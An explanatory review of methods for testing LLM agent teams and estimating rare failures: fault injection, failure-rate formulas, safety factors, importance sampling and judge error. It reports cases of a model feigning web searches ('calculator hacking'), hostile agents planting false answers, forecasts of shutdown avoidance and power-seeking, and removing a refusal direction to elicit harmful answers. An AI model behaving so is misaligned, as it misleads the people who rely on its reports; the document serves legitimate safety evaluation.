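Searching for the worst moment to delete a message can take a million model calls. It takes much less computation to choose a few faults in advance, inject each one at a fixed point in many runs, and count how often the team fails. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 29,000 runs.

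They used 100 tasks from five settings: an online shop, an administration website, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each task ran with three language models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and three team structures:

- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its findings to a verifier, and the verifier passes them to an agent that makes the final decision.
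- Flat: the same chain, but the worker's findings also go straight to the deciding agent.
- Hierarchical: one supervisor instructs the worker, receives its findings, checks them and decides.

### How a fault gets into a run

The injection software changes a message after the sender has written it and before the receiver reads it, without changing the models or tools. Zhou and colleagues list four points where it can do this. They left out the first, the message that hands the task to the team, because the team might never start without it. The other three are the request to the worker (I2), the observation that a tool or website returns (I3), and the handoff of the worker's findings (I4). In the purchasing team, these would be the request for quotes, the catalogue's reply and the scout's report to the analyst.

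The main experiment tested six faults and a clean condition. At I2, the request never arrived. At I4, the findings failed to arrive, missed a deadline, lacked required fields, contained false information or were replaced by an old message. The experiment ran each combination of the seven conditions, task, model and structure three times, for a total of 18,900 runs.

Every faulted run had a matching clean run with the same task, model, structure and repetition number. Messages in the clean runs also passed through the injection software, which forwarded them unchanged, so the software itself can't explain a difference between matched runs.

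Zhou and colleagues also checked that each fault took effect by comparing the message that arrived with the one the sender wrote. They excluded 318 of the 16,200 scheduled faults because the runs ended before the injection point, which left 15,882. Including the 318 would have mixed runs without an injected fault into the results.

Checking that a fault occurred matters more when agents can avoid it. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected faults into the replies of software tools. No fault occurred in 55 of their 450 runs with injection switched on, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. The average task-completion score fell by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% when those 55 were excluded.

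Even a fault that took effect may not support the conclusion that testers want to draw. If they insert a false delivery date and the buyer relies on it, they can say that the buyer ignored contrary evidence only if the buyer could see that evidence before using the date. *SSCBench* (2026) examines this condition in 1,191 faulted runs and finds that it materially affects the results.

### What 80% failure means

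Of the 15,882 applied faults, 80.2% ended in task failure. This figure depends heavily on the mix of teams, because the failure rate under faults was 47.0% for the flat team, 96.7% for the sequential team and 96.8% for the hierarchical team. Each structure supplied about a third of the runs, so the overall figure is roughly the average of these three rates.

Tasks that the teams would have failed anyway don't explain these numbers. When the matching run without the fault succeeded, adding the fault led to failure about 97% of the time for the sequential and hierarchical teams, and 37% to 62% of the time for the flat team, depending on the model.

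The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. For some tasks, a run passes only if the delivered evidence supports the final answer. In one forum task, the worker's message arrived without three required fields and the verifier accepted it, so the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. This definition suits an organisation that must be able to justify its decisions. The purchasing team's testers care whether the chairs arrive, so they would have counted the run as a success.

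About two thirds of the failures had complete records of how the team handled the fault. In 20.7% of these, nothing rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault occurred, so the failure was silent.

| Fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Findings lack required fields | 76.2% |
| Findings contain false information | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request never arrives | 2.3% |
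| Findings never arrive or miss the deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually stops some later step, which the software detects, but a well-formed message that lacks a fact doesn't interrupt the run. Testers who look only for error messages would therefore miss most failures caused by incomplete messages. To find those failures, they would have to check the outcome.

### Why the flat team survived

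The flat team has an advantage because the worker's findings split into two copies before the injection software touches them. A fault at the handoff damages one copy, and the deciding agent still receives the other. When the findings never arrived at the verifier, switching from the sequential to the flat structure turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures, a gain of 66.5 percentage points.

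If the fault comes earlier, both copies depend on the same missing information. For faults at I2 and I3, the structures' success rates differed by less than 0.7 points. The overall gap of 53% to 3% therefore comes largely from the choice of faults, because five of the six hit the one place where the flat team has a spare path. The flat team would have had no advantage if the only faults had been lost requests.

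Teams can also recover by looking up information again. On the administration website, agents consult tables repeatedly while they work. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs by sequential and hierarchical teams in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them, the team later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the same fault affected the handoff instead, the team had already finished consulting tables, and every run failed.

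Changing the model helped much less than changing the team's structure. In a set of matched runs with injected faults, switching to a different model prevented between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat structure prevented between 19% and 27%. Iannillo and colleagues also found that a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than a 20-billion-parameter one.

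The second path hardly reduces silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. It also helps only when the fault doesn't affect it. In a smaller test with 18 runs per condition, the flat team succeeded in every run when the fault hit only the handoff and in none when it hit every path. Real faults may well hit both paths, since both copies often travel through the same server. If half of them hit both, the gain of 66.5 points would shrink to about 33. Redundant flight software also loses its benefit when its versions fail together.

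### From a conditional rate to an overall one

A failure rate measured with injected faults is a conditional failure rate. To get the overall rate, testers have to multiply it by how often the fault occurs and add the failures that happen without it:

$$R=q f_1+(1-q)f_0.$$

Here $q$ is the share of ordinary runs in which the fault occurs, $f_1$ is the failure rate in runs with the fault, and $f_0$ is the failure rate in runs without it. Injection measures $f_1$ and clean runs measure $f_0$, but neither measures $q$.

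Suppose a team fails in one run in 1,000 without faults, and its conditional rates match Zhou and colleagues' results (97% and 47%). Its overall failure rate then depends mostly on $q$.

| Share of runs with the fault | Sequential team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.07% | 0.57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.110% | 0.105% |

In the top row, the second path halves the failure rate. In the bottom row it makes almost no difference, because nearly all the failures happen without the fault.

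Ordinary runs are a slow way to learn about a rare fault. If a fault occurs in one run in 10,000 and always causes failure, testers need about 30,000 runs, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a hundred model calls per run, that is three million calls. Even then, if they saw the fault exactly once, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency would run from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. Injecting the fault into ten runs would reveal the failure much sooner, but it wouldn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary runs.

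Testers can often measure $q$ without running any agents. For example, if a company's message server lost 2,000 of the ten million messages it handled last month, its loss rate was one in 5,000. This estimate is accurate to within about 4% if the losses were independent. A simulation of a few thousand runs could not estimate the rate as precisely.

However, the log must record the same kind of event that the testers inject. Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the agents' underlying network, for example by delaying or dropping packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In 36% of 3,600 such runs, the agents' messages showed none of the symptoms they tracked. A fixed delay sometimes made a message late (58%) and sometimes made it time out (42%). A log of lost packets would therefore give the wrong $q$ for lost messages.

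The timing of faults also matters. If the server loses messages mostly on busy days, which is also when suppliers mostly run out of chairs, then injecting losses into simulations of quiet days will underestimate $f_1$.

### Faults drawn from incident reports

Some testers without logs choose the fault rates themselves. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defined light, medium and heavy stress as faults in about 5–10%, 15–20% and 25–30% of tool calls. At 20% per call, an agent that makes five calls meets at least one fault in 67% of its runs. If real tools failed in 0.5% of calls, the same agent would meet a fault in 2.5% of its runs. Rates like Gupta's are useful for comparing agents under the same stress, but the resulting success rates don't predict how often agents succeed in ordinary use.

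Iannillo and colleagues based their injected faults on real failure reports. They collected discussions from 1,774 public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads by what had gone wrong and whether the problem was permanent, intermittent or brief. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads to check how reliable the labels were. About 70% of the reported failures appeared as explicit error messages. In the resulting mix of injected faults, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% brief.

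With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, so they mostly delivered poor work instead of stopping.

This method supplies part of what the overall rate requires. With several kinds of fault, and at most one per run, the formula becomes

$$R=q\sum_j w_j f_j+(1-q)f_0,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of faults that are of kind $j$ and $f_j$ is the failure rate after such a fault. Incident reports provide an estimate of each $w_j$. They still don't provide $q$, and Iannillo and colleagues state plainly that their figures are not operational failure rates.

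The estimates of $w_j$ are also biased, because people report tools that are always broken but rarely report one that timed out once and worked on the second try. Suppose a team fails after 60% of permanent faults and 5% of other faults. With the reported mix, the team fails after about 55% of faults. If only 10% of real faults were permanent, it would fail after about 11%. Iannillo and colleagues sensibly describe their mix as a stress test.

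### Branching from a saved state

Testers can also cut costs by not repeating the uneventful part of each run. They save the simulation at an interesting moment and continue from there many times, with and without a disturbance. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) did this with a customer-support agent. At every step that a task required, they ran eight undisturbed continuations and eight under each of eight disturbances, such as a tampered tool reply or a misleading message, making 72 from each saved state.

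A task that checks whether a customer can have a refund had passed the earlier tests of conversation quality, but only three of eight undisturbed continuations from its first saved state succeeded. The 95% interval for that success rate is 14% to 69%. Eight continuations are too few for most comparisons. If all eight succeeded without a disturbance, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if three or fewer of eight succeeded with it.

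Branching is well suited to measuring the effect of a disturbance, because both sets of continuations share the same past. It is less suited to estimating an average failure rate. Suppose the saved state lies 80% of the way through a run. Reaching that state once and running twenty continuations from it takes as much computation as 4.8 full runs. But if the shared past gives the outcomes a correlation of 0.5, the twenty continuations are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent runs, by the earlier formula for dependent runs. In this example, branching reduces the computation needed to estimate the average only if the correlation is below about 0.17.

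Testers can estimate part of the overall failure rate from branches if they also count how often ordinary runs reach the kind of state they saved. If the buyer has to decide with a question still unanswered in 2% of runs, and 5% of branches from such states fail, then failures of this kind occur in 0.1% of runs. Testers should estimate the 5% from many saved runs, since any one of them may be unusual.

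### Cheap stand-ins for model calls

Some questions need so many runs that calling a language model for each one would be too expensive. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates agents that ask each other questions and store the answers. To run hundreds of repetitions, it replaces the language model with a simple rule. An agent gives the stored answer if it has one and otherwise replies "I don't know". If a hostile agent planted the stored answer and it is false, the agent passes it on with 80% probability, because the real model did so about 80% of the time.

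Simulations using the rule developed similarly to those using the model, and the agents' accuracy was nearly identical. The rule then made it possible to simulate up to 100,000 agents, with 30 repetitions of each set-up. In one series, ten hostile agents spread a false answer through networks in which each agent had about nine contacts. The false answer reached every other agent in a network of 100, but only 1% of the others in a network of 100,000.

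A rule like this can fail only in the ways its programmers included, so an agent that invents a contact list, as in the experiment described at the start, would never appear. The rule probably worked well here because the agents had a simple job. The 80% figure came from one planted phrase and may not hold for a subtler lie.

For the purchasing team, combining the two would be safer. A stand-in could simulate the timing of messages, retries and supplier replies over a million orders, and estimate $q$ by counting how often the buyer has to decide without a confirmed delivery date. The real agents would then run only a sample of those orders to estimate $f_1$.

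*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test system for customer-service agents that also uses stand-ins, simulating replies from tools that would change real records. It runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught broken tool calls. However, it doesn't test the real tools' delays, lasting changes or side effects, so it can't show how often those cause problems.

### Repeating the intervention

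Runs with the same injected fault can end differently. The 110 runs with a lost observation all used the same model, and two thirds of them recovered. A tester who made only one run could have concluded that the fault was fatal or that it was harmless. If ten out of ten runs fail, the failure rate given the fault is above 74% with 95% confidence, and if all ten recover, it is below 26%.

Zhou and colleagues used three repetitions, which leaves the results for individual tasks uncertain. If a fault is fatal half the time, all three runs will have the same outcome a quarter of the time, and the task will look as though it always fails or always survives. Their conclusions are reliable because they are based on thousands of pooled runs.

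Gupta's comparison of two agent designs needed more runs. The simpler design, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). The other, which also reflects on its mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that the simpler design recovers better, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

Effects on running time are even noisier. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes programs. They ran 30 tasks five times in each condition. Runs with the delay took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median difference was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for most of the average. Some of those runs might have been long anyway.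 Two undisturbed runs can easily differ by a minute, which would look like a sixtyfold amplification of a one-second delay. Comparing undisturbed runs with each other in the same way would show how much of the effect is noise.

When the fault varies between runs, a test needs repeating for a second reason, since each run samples both the fault and the agents' response. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test that flips two random bits in one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The test included 15 to 25 faulted runs of each task, each with a different flip, and 8 to 13 clean runs. Repeating one flip 25 times would have measured that flip's effect well but provided little information about the effects of other flips.

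### How large should a safety factor be?

The real failure rate may differ from the simulated one, even when testers have a good estimate of the overall rate in simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend a safety factor to account for this gap. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a simple environment and larger for a complex one. They don't give any numbers, and the factor is hard to justify without comparing simulated rates with real ones.

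OpenAI has made such a comparison for chat models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the model's release, in real conversations.

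Over three releases, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A safety factor of 5 would therefore have covered most kinds of misbehaviour, but the worst error was about four times larger than that. A factor of 21 would have covered all 20 kinds. If a new kind came from the same population, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the largest error so far, so 21 is roughly a 95% safety factor for that simulation. But it would make most of the other estimates far too pessimistic.

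The number probably doesn't apply to a team of agents. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply at a time and started from real conversations, which also made the model about as unlikely to suspect a test as in normal use. A simulated office with invented suppliers has much more room for error. However, Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. If the software had matched exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This supports Reid and colleagues' view that the factor should depend on how realistic the simulation is, but nobody knew in advance that the prediction for calculator hacking would be the one to go wrong.

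For agents, realism depends heavily on the tools. Williams and colleagues also studied about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to other services, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these additions, the rate was 11.6%. Starting from recorded sessions also helps fault testing, because the records include real timeouts and lost connections at roughly their natural frequency.

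The purchasing company could work out its own factor during a pilot in which a person approves each order. If the simulation predicts that 1% of orders will lack a confirmed delivery date and the pilot shows 3%, the factor for that event is 3. The factor could differ for late chairs, as the variation among OpenAI's 20 categories suggests, so the company should compare as many kinds of event as it can.

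Multiplying the observed failure rate also doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because the result is always zero. Testers should instead multiply the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that bound is 0.1%, so a factor of 5 raises it to 0.5% and a factor of 21 raises it to 2.1%.

### Failures that no fault on the list would cause

Calculator hacking occurred without any fault. The model misused a working browser, and no messages were lost, so injecting tool failures and dropping messages would not have led testers to the problem. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of ordinary simulated replies would have exposed it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is a good reason to spend part of any testing budget on runs without injected faults and to read them for problems that nobody has defined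 yet.

Lists of faults also omit some that their own categories allow. Zhou and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fault that an agent can observe, which at three injection points make 21 possible single faults and 210 pairs. Their main experiments covered eight of the single faults, and they largely left persistent and simultaneous faults to future work, although an outage often causes both. Their method also excludes faults inside the model, such as flipped bits.

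Testers can't calculate what share of a team's possible behaviour their list covers, because nobody knows how to describe all of that behaviour. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a tool that generates varied tests for multi-agent systems and steers them towards behaviour that earlier tests haven't triggered, describes this as an open problem. Ordinary runs don't need such a description, but they reveal rare failures slowly.

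## Estimating very rare outputs of language models

Calculator hacking appeared in only a few replies out of 10,000. A failure can be that rare because the input is unusual and the model nearly always responds badly to it, or because the input is ordinary and the model happens to sample an unusual output.

Suppose the buyer in the purchasing team pays without a delivery date in one order out of 10,000. One order in 10,000 might have wording that misleads the buyer every time, or every order might carry the same one-in-10,000 risk. Running 10,000 orders once each would produce about one failure in either case. Rerunning the failed order would distinguish the two cases, because it would keep failing in the first and almost never fail again in the second. Searching for dangerous orders helps only in the first case. In the second, testers have to make the buyer more likely to produce the words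 that lead to the failure.

Nearly all the research on this concerns single models that answer single prompts, often harmful requests that the model ought to refuse.

### Ten thousand answers to one prompt

The simplest way to look for unusual outputs is to ask the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. They compared one answer per request, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

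| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe if each answers once, but 10,000 answers separate them by ten percentage points.

Another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the tested model never misbehaved. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because a false alarm rate of only about one in 50,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9%, though the rate could be higher on other models' answers.

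This experiment used 3.1 million answers per model. Broadwater (2026) estimates in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that one answer and its verdict take about 1,800 tokens. At that length, each model would need about 5.6 billion tokens.

Broadwater's own tests were much smaller, with 20 to 100 answers to each of 90 prompts from four models. The estimated failure rates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but these failures were common. At temperature zero, 5.4% of Gemma 3N's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's were harmful. When a failure is rare, 100 answers to a prompt may contain none, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on its rate no tighter than 3%.

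The comparison between these two models also depended on what counted as a failure. Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful answers counted, 11 times as often if other failures to refuse counted too, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish counted as well.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before users send it millions. The worst of the users' queries will probably be more dangerous than anything in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how much more dangerous it would be.

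The forecast starts from the elicitation probability of a query, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe in a single test, but it is far more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion. The forecast has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
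2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share.
4. Extend the line until the share is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment.

If the fitted line has slope $a$ (a negative number) and intercept $b$, then

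$$\ln\frac1n=a\psi_n+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. If $p_n$ is written as a power of ten, the size of its exponent shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of purchasing orders fail at least one time in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one time in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of orders, the worst of 10,000 orders will fail about one time in 460 ($10^{-2.67}$), and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60 ($10^{-1.78}$).

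The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect their scores to follow this pattern but no proof, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

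Most of their tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, sent to Claude models from 2024. They chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, rather than sampling thousands of answers. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% did. The average error was more than a factor of ten even with 1,000 test queries, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 100 on average.

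The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Across all the worst-query settings, the method tended to overestimate the risk, but 34% of its forecasts were too low. The figure was 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together pose more risk than the single worst query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer will be harmful. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

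They also tested behaviours closer to those that worry people about agents, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes) and asked it multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test set made the bad option more likely than the other, the forecast of the bad option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

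All these forecasts assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind. Users who adapt their requests after each refusal violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that case. They also didn't forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in queries, although popular models receive billions.

When failures cluster on a few inputs, testers can also learn which inputs those are and sample them more often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* did this with arithmetic problems whose names and numbers varied. In one problem, 82% of a small model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million ordinary samples. In the paper's tests, concentrating on the error-prone inputs required up to 156 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but errors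 in those tests were more common than one in 100,000.

The same experiments show why it matters whether a rare failure comes from an unlucky draw or from the input. The researchers took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes most errors of the first kind and keeps those of the second. For one model and problem, the saving grew from about 4-fold with four votes to 16-fold with sixteen.

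### Sampling from an altered model

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives rare harmful outputs to a fixed prompt. Uesato and colleagues used the same method for simulated drivers, choosing more dangerous starts. For language models, testers instead sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

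Angell and colleagues made their altered models without any training. A model's internal activations differ, on average, between harmful and harmless requests, and this average difference defines a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less.

If the altered model differs too much from the original, the weights become very uneven, and a few answers dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Switching makes sense if a refusal depends mainly on how the answer begins, because a model that has started to comply will often continue. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix and when to switch.

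This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often a model responds to harmless questions with flattery or invented facts, and it helped most where these were rare.

The reference values in this comparison were rough. Each came from 10,000 ordinary answers, so a reference of one in 10,000 means a single harmful answer, with a 95% interval from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison excluded requests with no harmful answer in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to about one in 200 billion, and the experiment cannot confirm them.

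Yang and colleagues could check their estimates because they chose events whose true probability they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event was a particular word appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. At each position, the model assigns some probability to that word even when it writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, then averaging the totals over many passages, gives an accurate reference value even for a word that almost never occurs.

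The altered model is a copy of the original, trained on two competing goals. One makes the target word more likely, and the other penalises the copy for drifting from the original. When the weights become too uneven, the software increases the penalty. The training needs no examples of the rare event, which is an advantage over Angell and colleagues' method when nobody has seen the failure.

The models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), were tiny by current standards. On GPT-2 Small, for words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including training. After training, for a typical event rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is a wide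 margin, but ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

The reduction in computation shrank quickly as events became more complicated. It was at most 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order, and at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common of the ordered events, which happened about once in 400 passages, training took so much computation that the method used about 60 times as much as ordinary sampling.

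The probability of a real failure is harder still to estimate, because someone has to decide what the training should make more likely. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a step that the failure requires. If the worry is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, training could make the delete command more likely. For the purchasing team, the step could be a call to the payment tool before the supplier has confirmed a date. They haven't tested this on realistic agent failures. If the failure can also happen by a route that training made less likely, the estimate can be too low with no visible sign of error, which is the problem Arief and colleagues identified.

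Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a complete answer and repeatedly proposes edits, accepting or rejecting each one so that the search moves towards unusual text. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their own events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) draws every token from the original model but continues more samples from the promising half-finished answers. A similar method might suit teams of agents, where testers already branch runs from saved states.

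Estimates that need less computation also make it possible to compare many wordings of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 of their requests. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Testers who tried only the original wording would rate this request as extremely safe, however many answers they sampled.

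They then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict how bad the worst of the other 70% would be, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests could be much harder.

### Estimates without access to the weights

Steering a model's activations or training a copy of it requires the model's weights, which most companies don't have for the commercial models they use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses. It estimates how rare dangerous inputs are, rather than the probability that a given input produces a bad output.

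The method, called RareTrap, first needs prompts drawn from a known distribution. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small language model to turn them into a prompt of about 40 tokens. Similar numbers tend to give similar prompts, so it can search by changing the numbers slightly. The method then works in stages.

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and score the severity of each response, for instance by its length.
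2. Keep the worst 10%, and use the mildest of these as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that produced them, accepting only changes whose responses still reach the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until many responses reach the target severity.

Each completed stage multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, with intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set of prompts, 33.5% reached the target, so the final estimate was $0.1^3\times0.335$, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

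In four tests on open-weight models, the average estimate agreed with the result of direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for events too rare to check by sampling.

They also warn that their figures aren't deployment rates. The prompts are close to random strings, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them in the first stage. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results are useful for comparing models on the same strange prompts, or for collecting examples of a problem to fix.

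The staged search, like the search for aircraft collisions, needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length is such a score. Counting the warnings the buyer ignored before paying would work only if ignoring two is a step towards ignoring three.

### A judge with 1% false alarms

A judge that sometimes flags good runs can distort the estimate of a rare failure more than a shortage of samples does. For example, if 100,000 runs have a true failure rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches every failure but also flags 1% of the good runs will flag 100 real failures and 999 good runs. The measured rate is then 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only 9% of the flagged runs are failures. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on about 1.1%.

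*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that unadjusted scores from an imperfect judge are generally too high when the true rate is low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged cases are false alarms.

There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives as follows. If the judge catches a share $s$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of good runs, a true rate $\theta$ produces a measured rate of

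$$m=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s=1$, $f=0.01$ and $m=0.01099$, this gives back exactly 0.1%. But testers rarely know $f$ precisely enough. If they assume 1% when the real figure is 0.9%, the corrected rate is about zero. If they assume 1% when the real figure is 1.1%, it is 0.2%, twice the true rate. Measuring $f$ to within even 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 150,000 good runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is even less stable when the judge barely distinguishes good runs from bad ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

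It is much easier to have people read every flagged run. In this example, they would read 1,099 runs and find the 100 real failures without needing to know $f$. The resulting estimate would be accurate to within about 20%.

This doesn't help with failures that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained failures. No correction can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero, so people have to read some of the unflagged runs. But if they read 3,000 unflagged runs and find no failures, the missed failures could still amount to 0.1% of runs, as many as the judge caught.

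### Longer runs and more agents

Researchers have checked these estimates only for single models, and mostly for single replies. Nobody seems to have tested them on agents that respond to one another, where importance sampling in particular has problems.

The weight of an output is a product with one factor for every token:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability for token $y_t$ given the text so far, $q$ is the altered model's, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Small differences between the models therefore multiply, even where they have nothing to do with the failure.

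If every token is a choice between two equally likely words that don't affect the outcome, and the altered model picks one of them 55% of the time, each token multiplies the average squared weight by $0.5^2/0.55+0.5^2/0.45$, or about 1.01. After 100 tokens, 100,000 weighted samples are worth about 37,000 equally weighted ones, and after 1,000 tokens they are worth about four. With three agents writing 1,000 tokens each, the estimate would be useless.

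Yang and colleagues' longest passages had 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before answering, which can write thousands of tokens before acting. They propose a formula for conversations that multiplies the weights of all the model's turns, but they haven't tested it.

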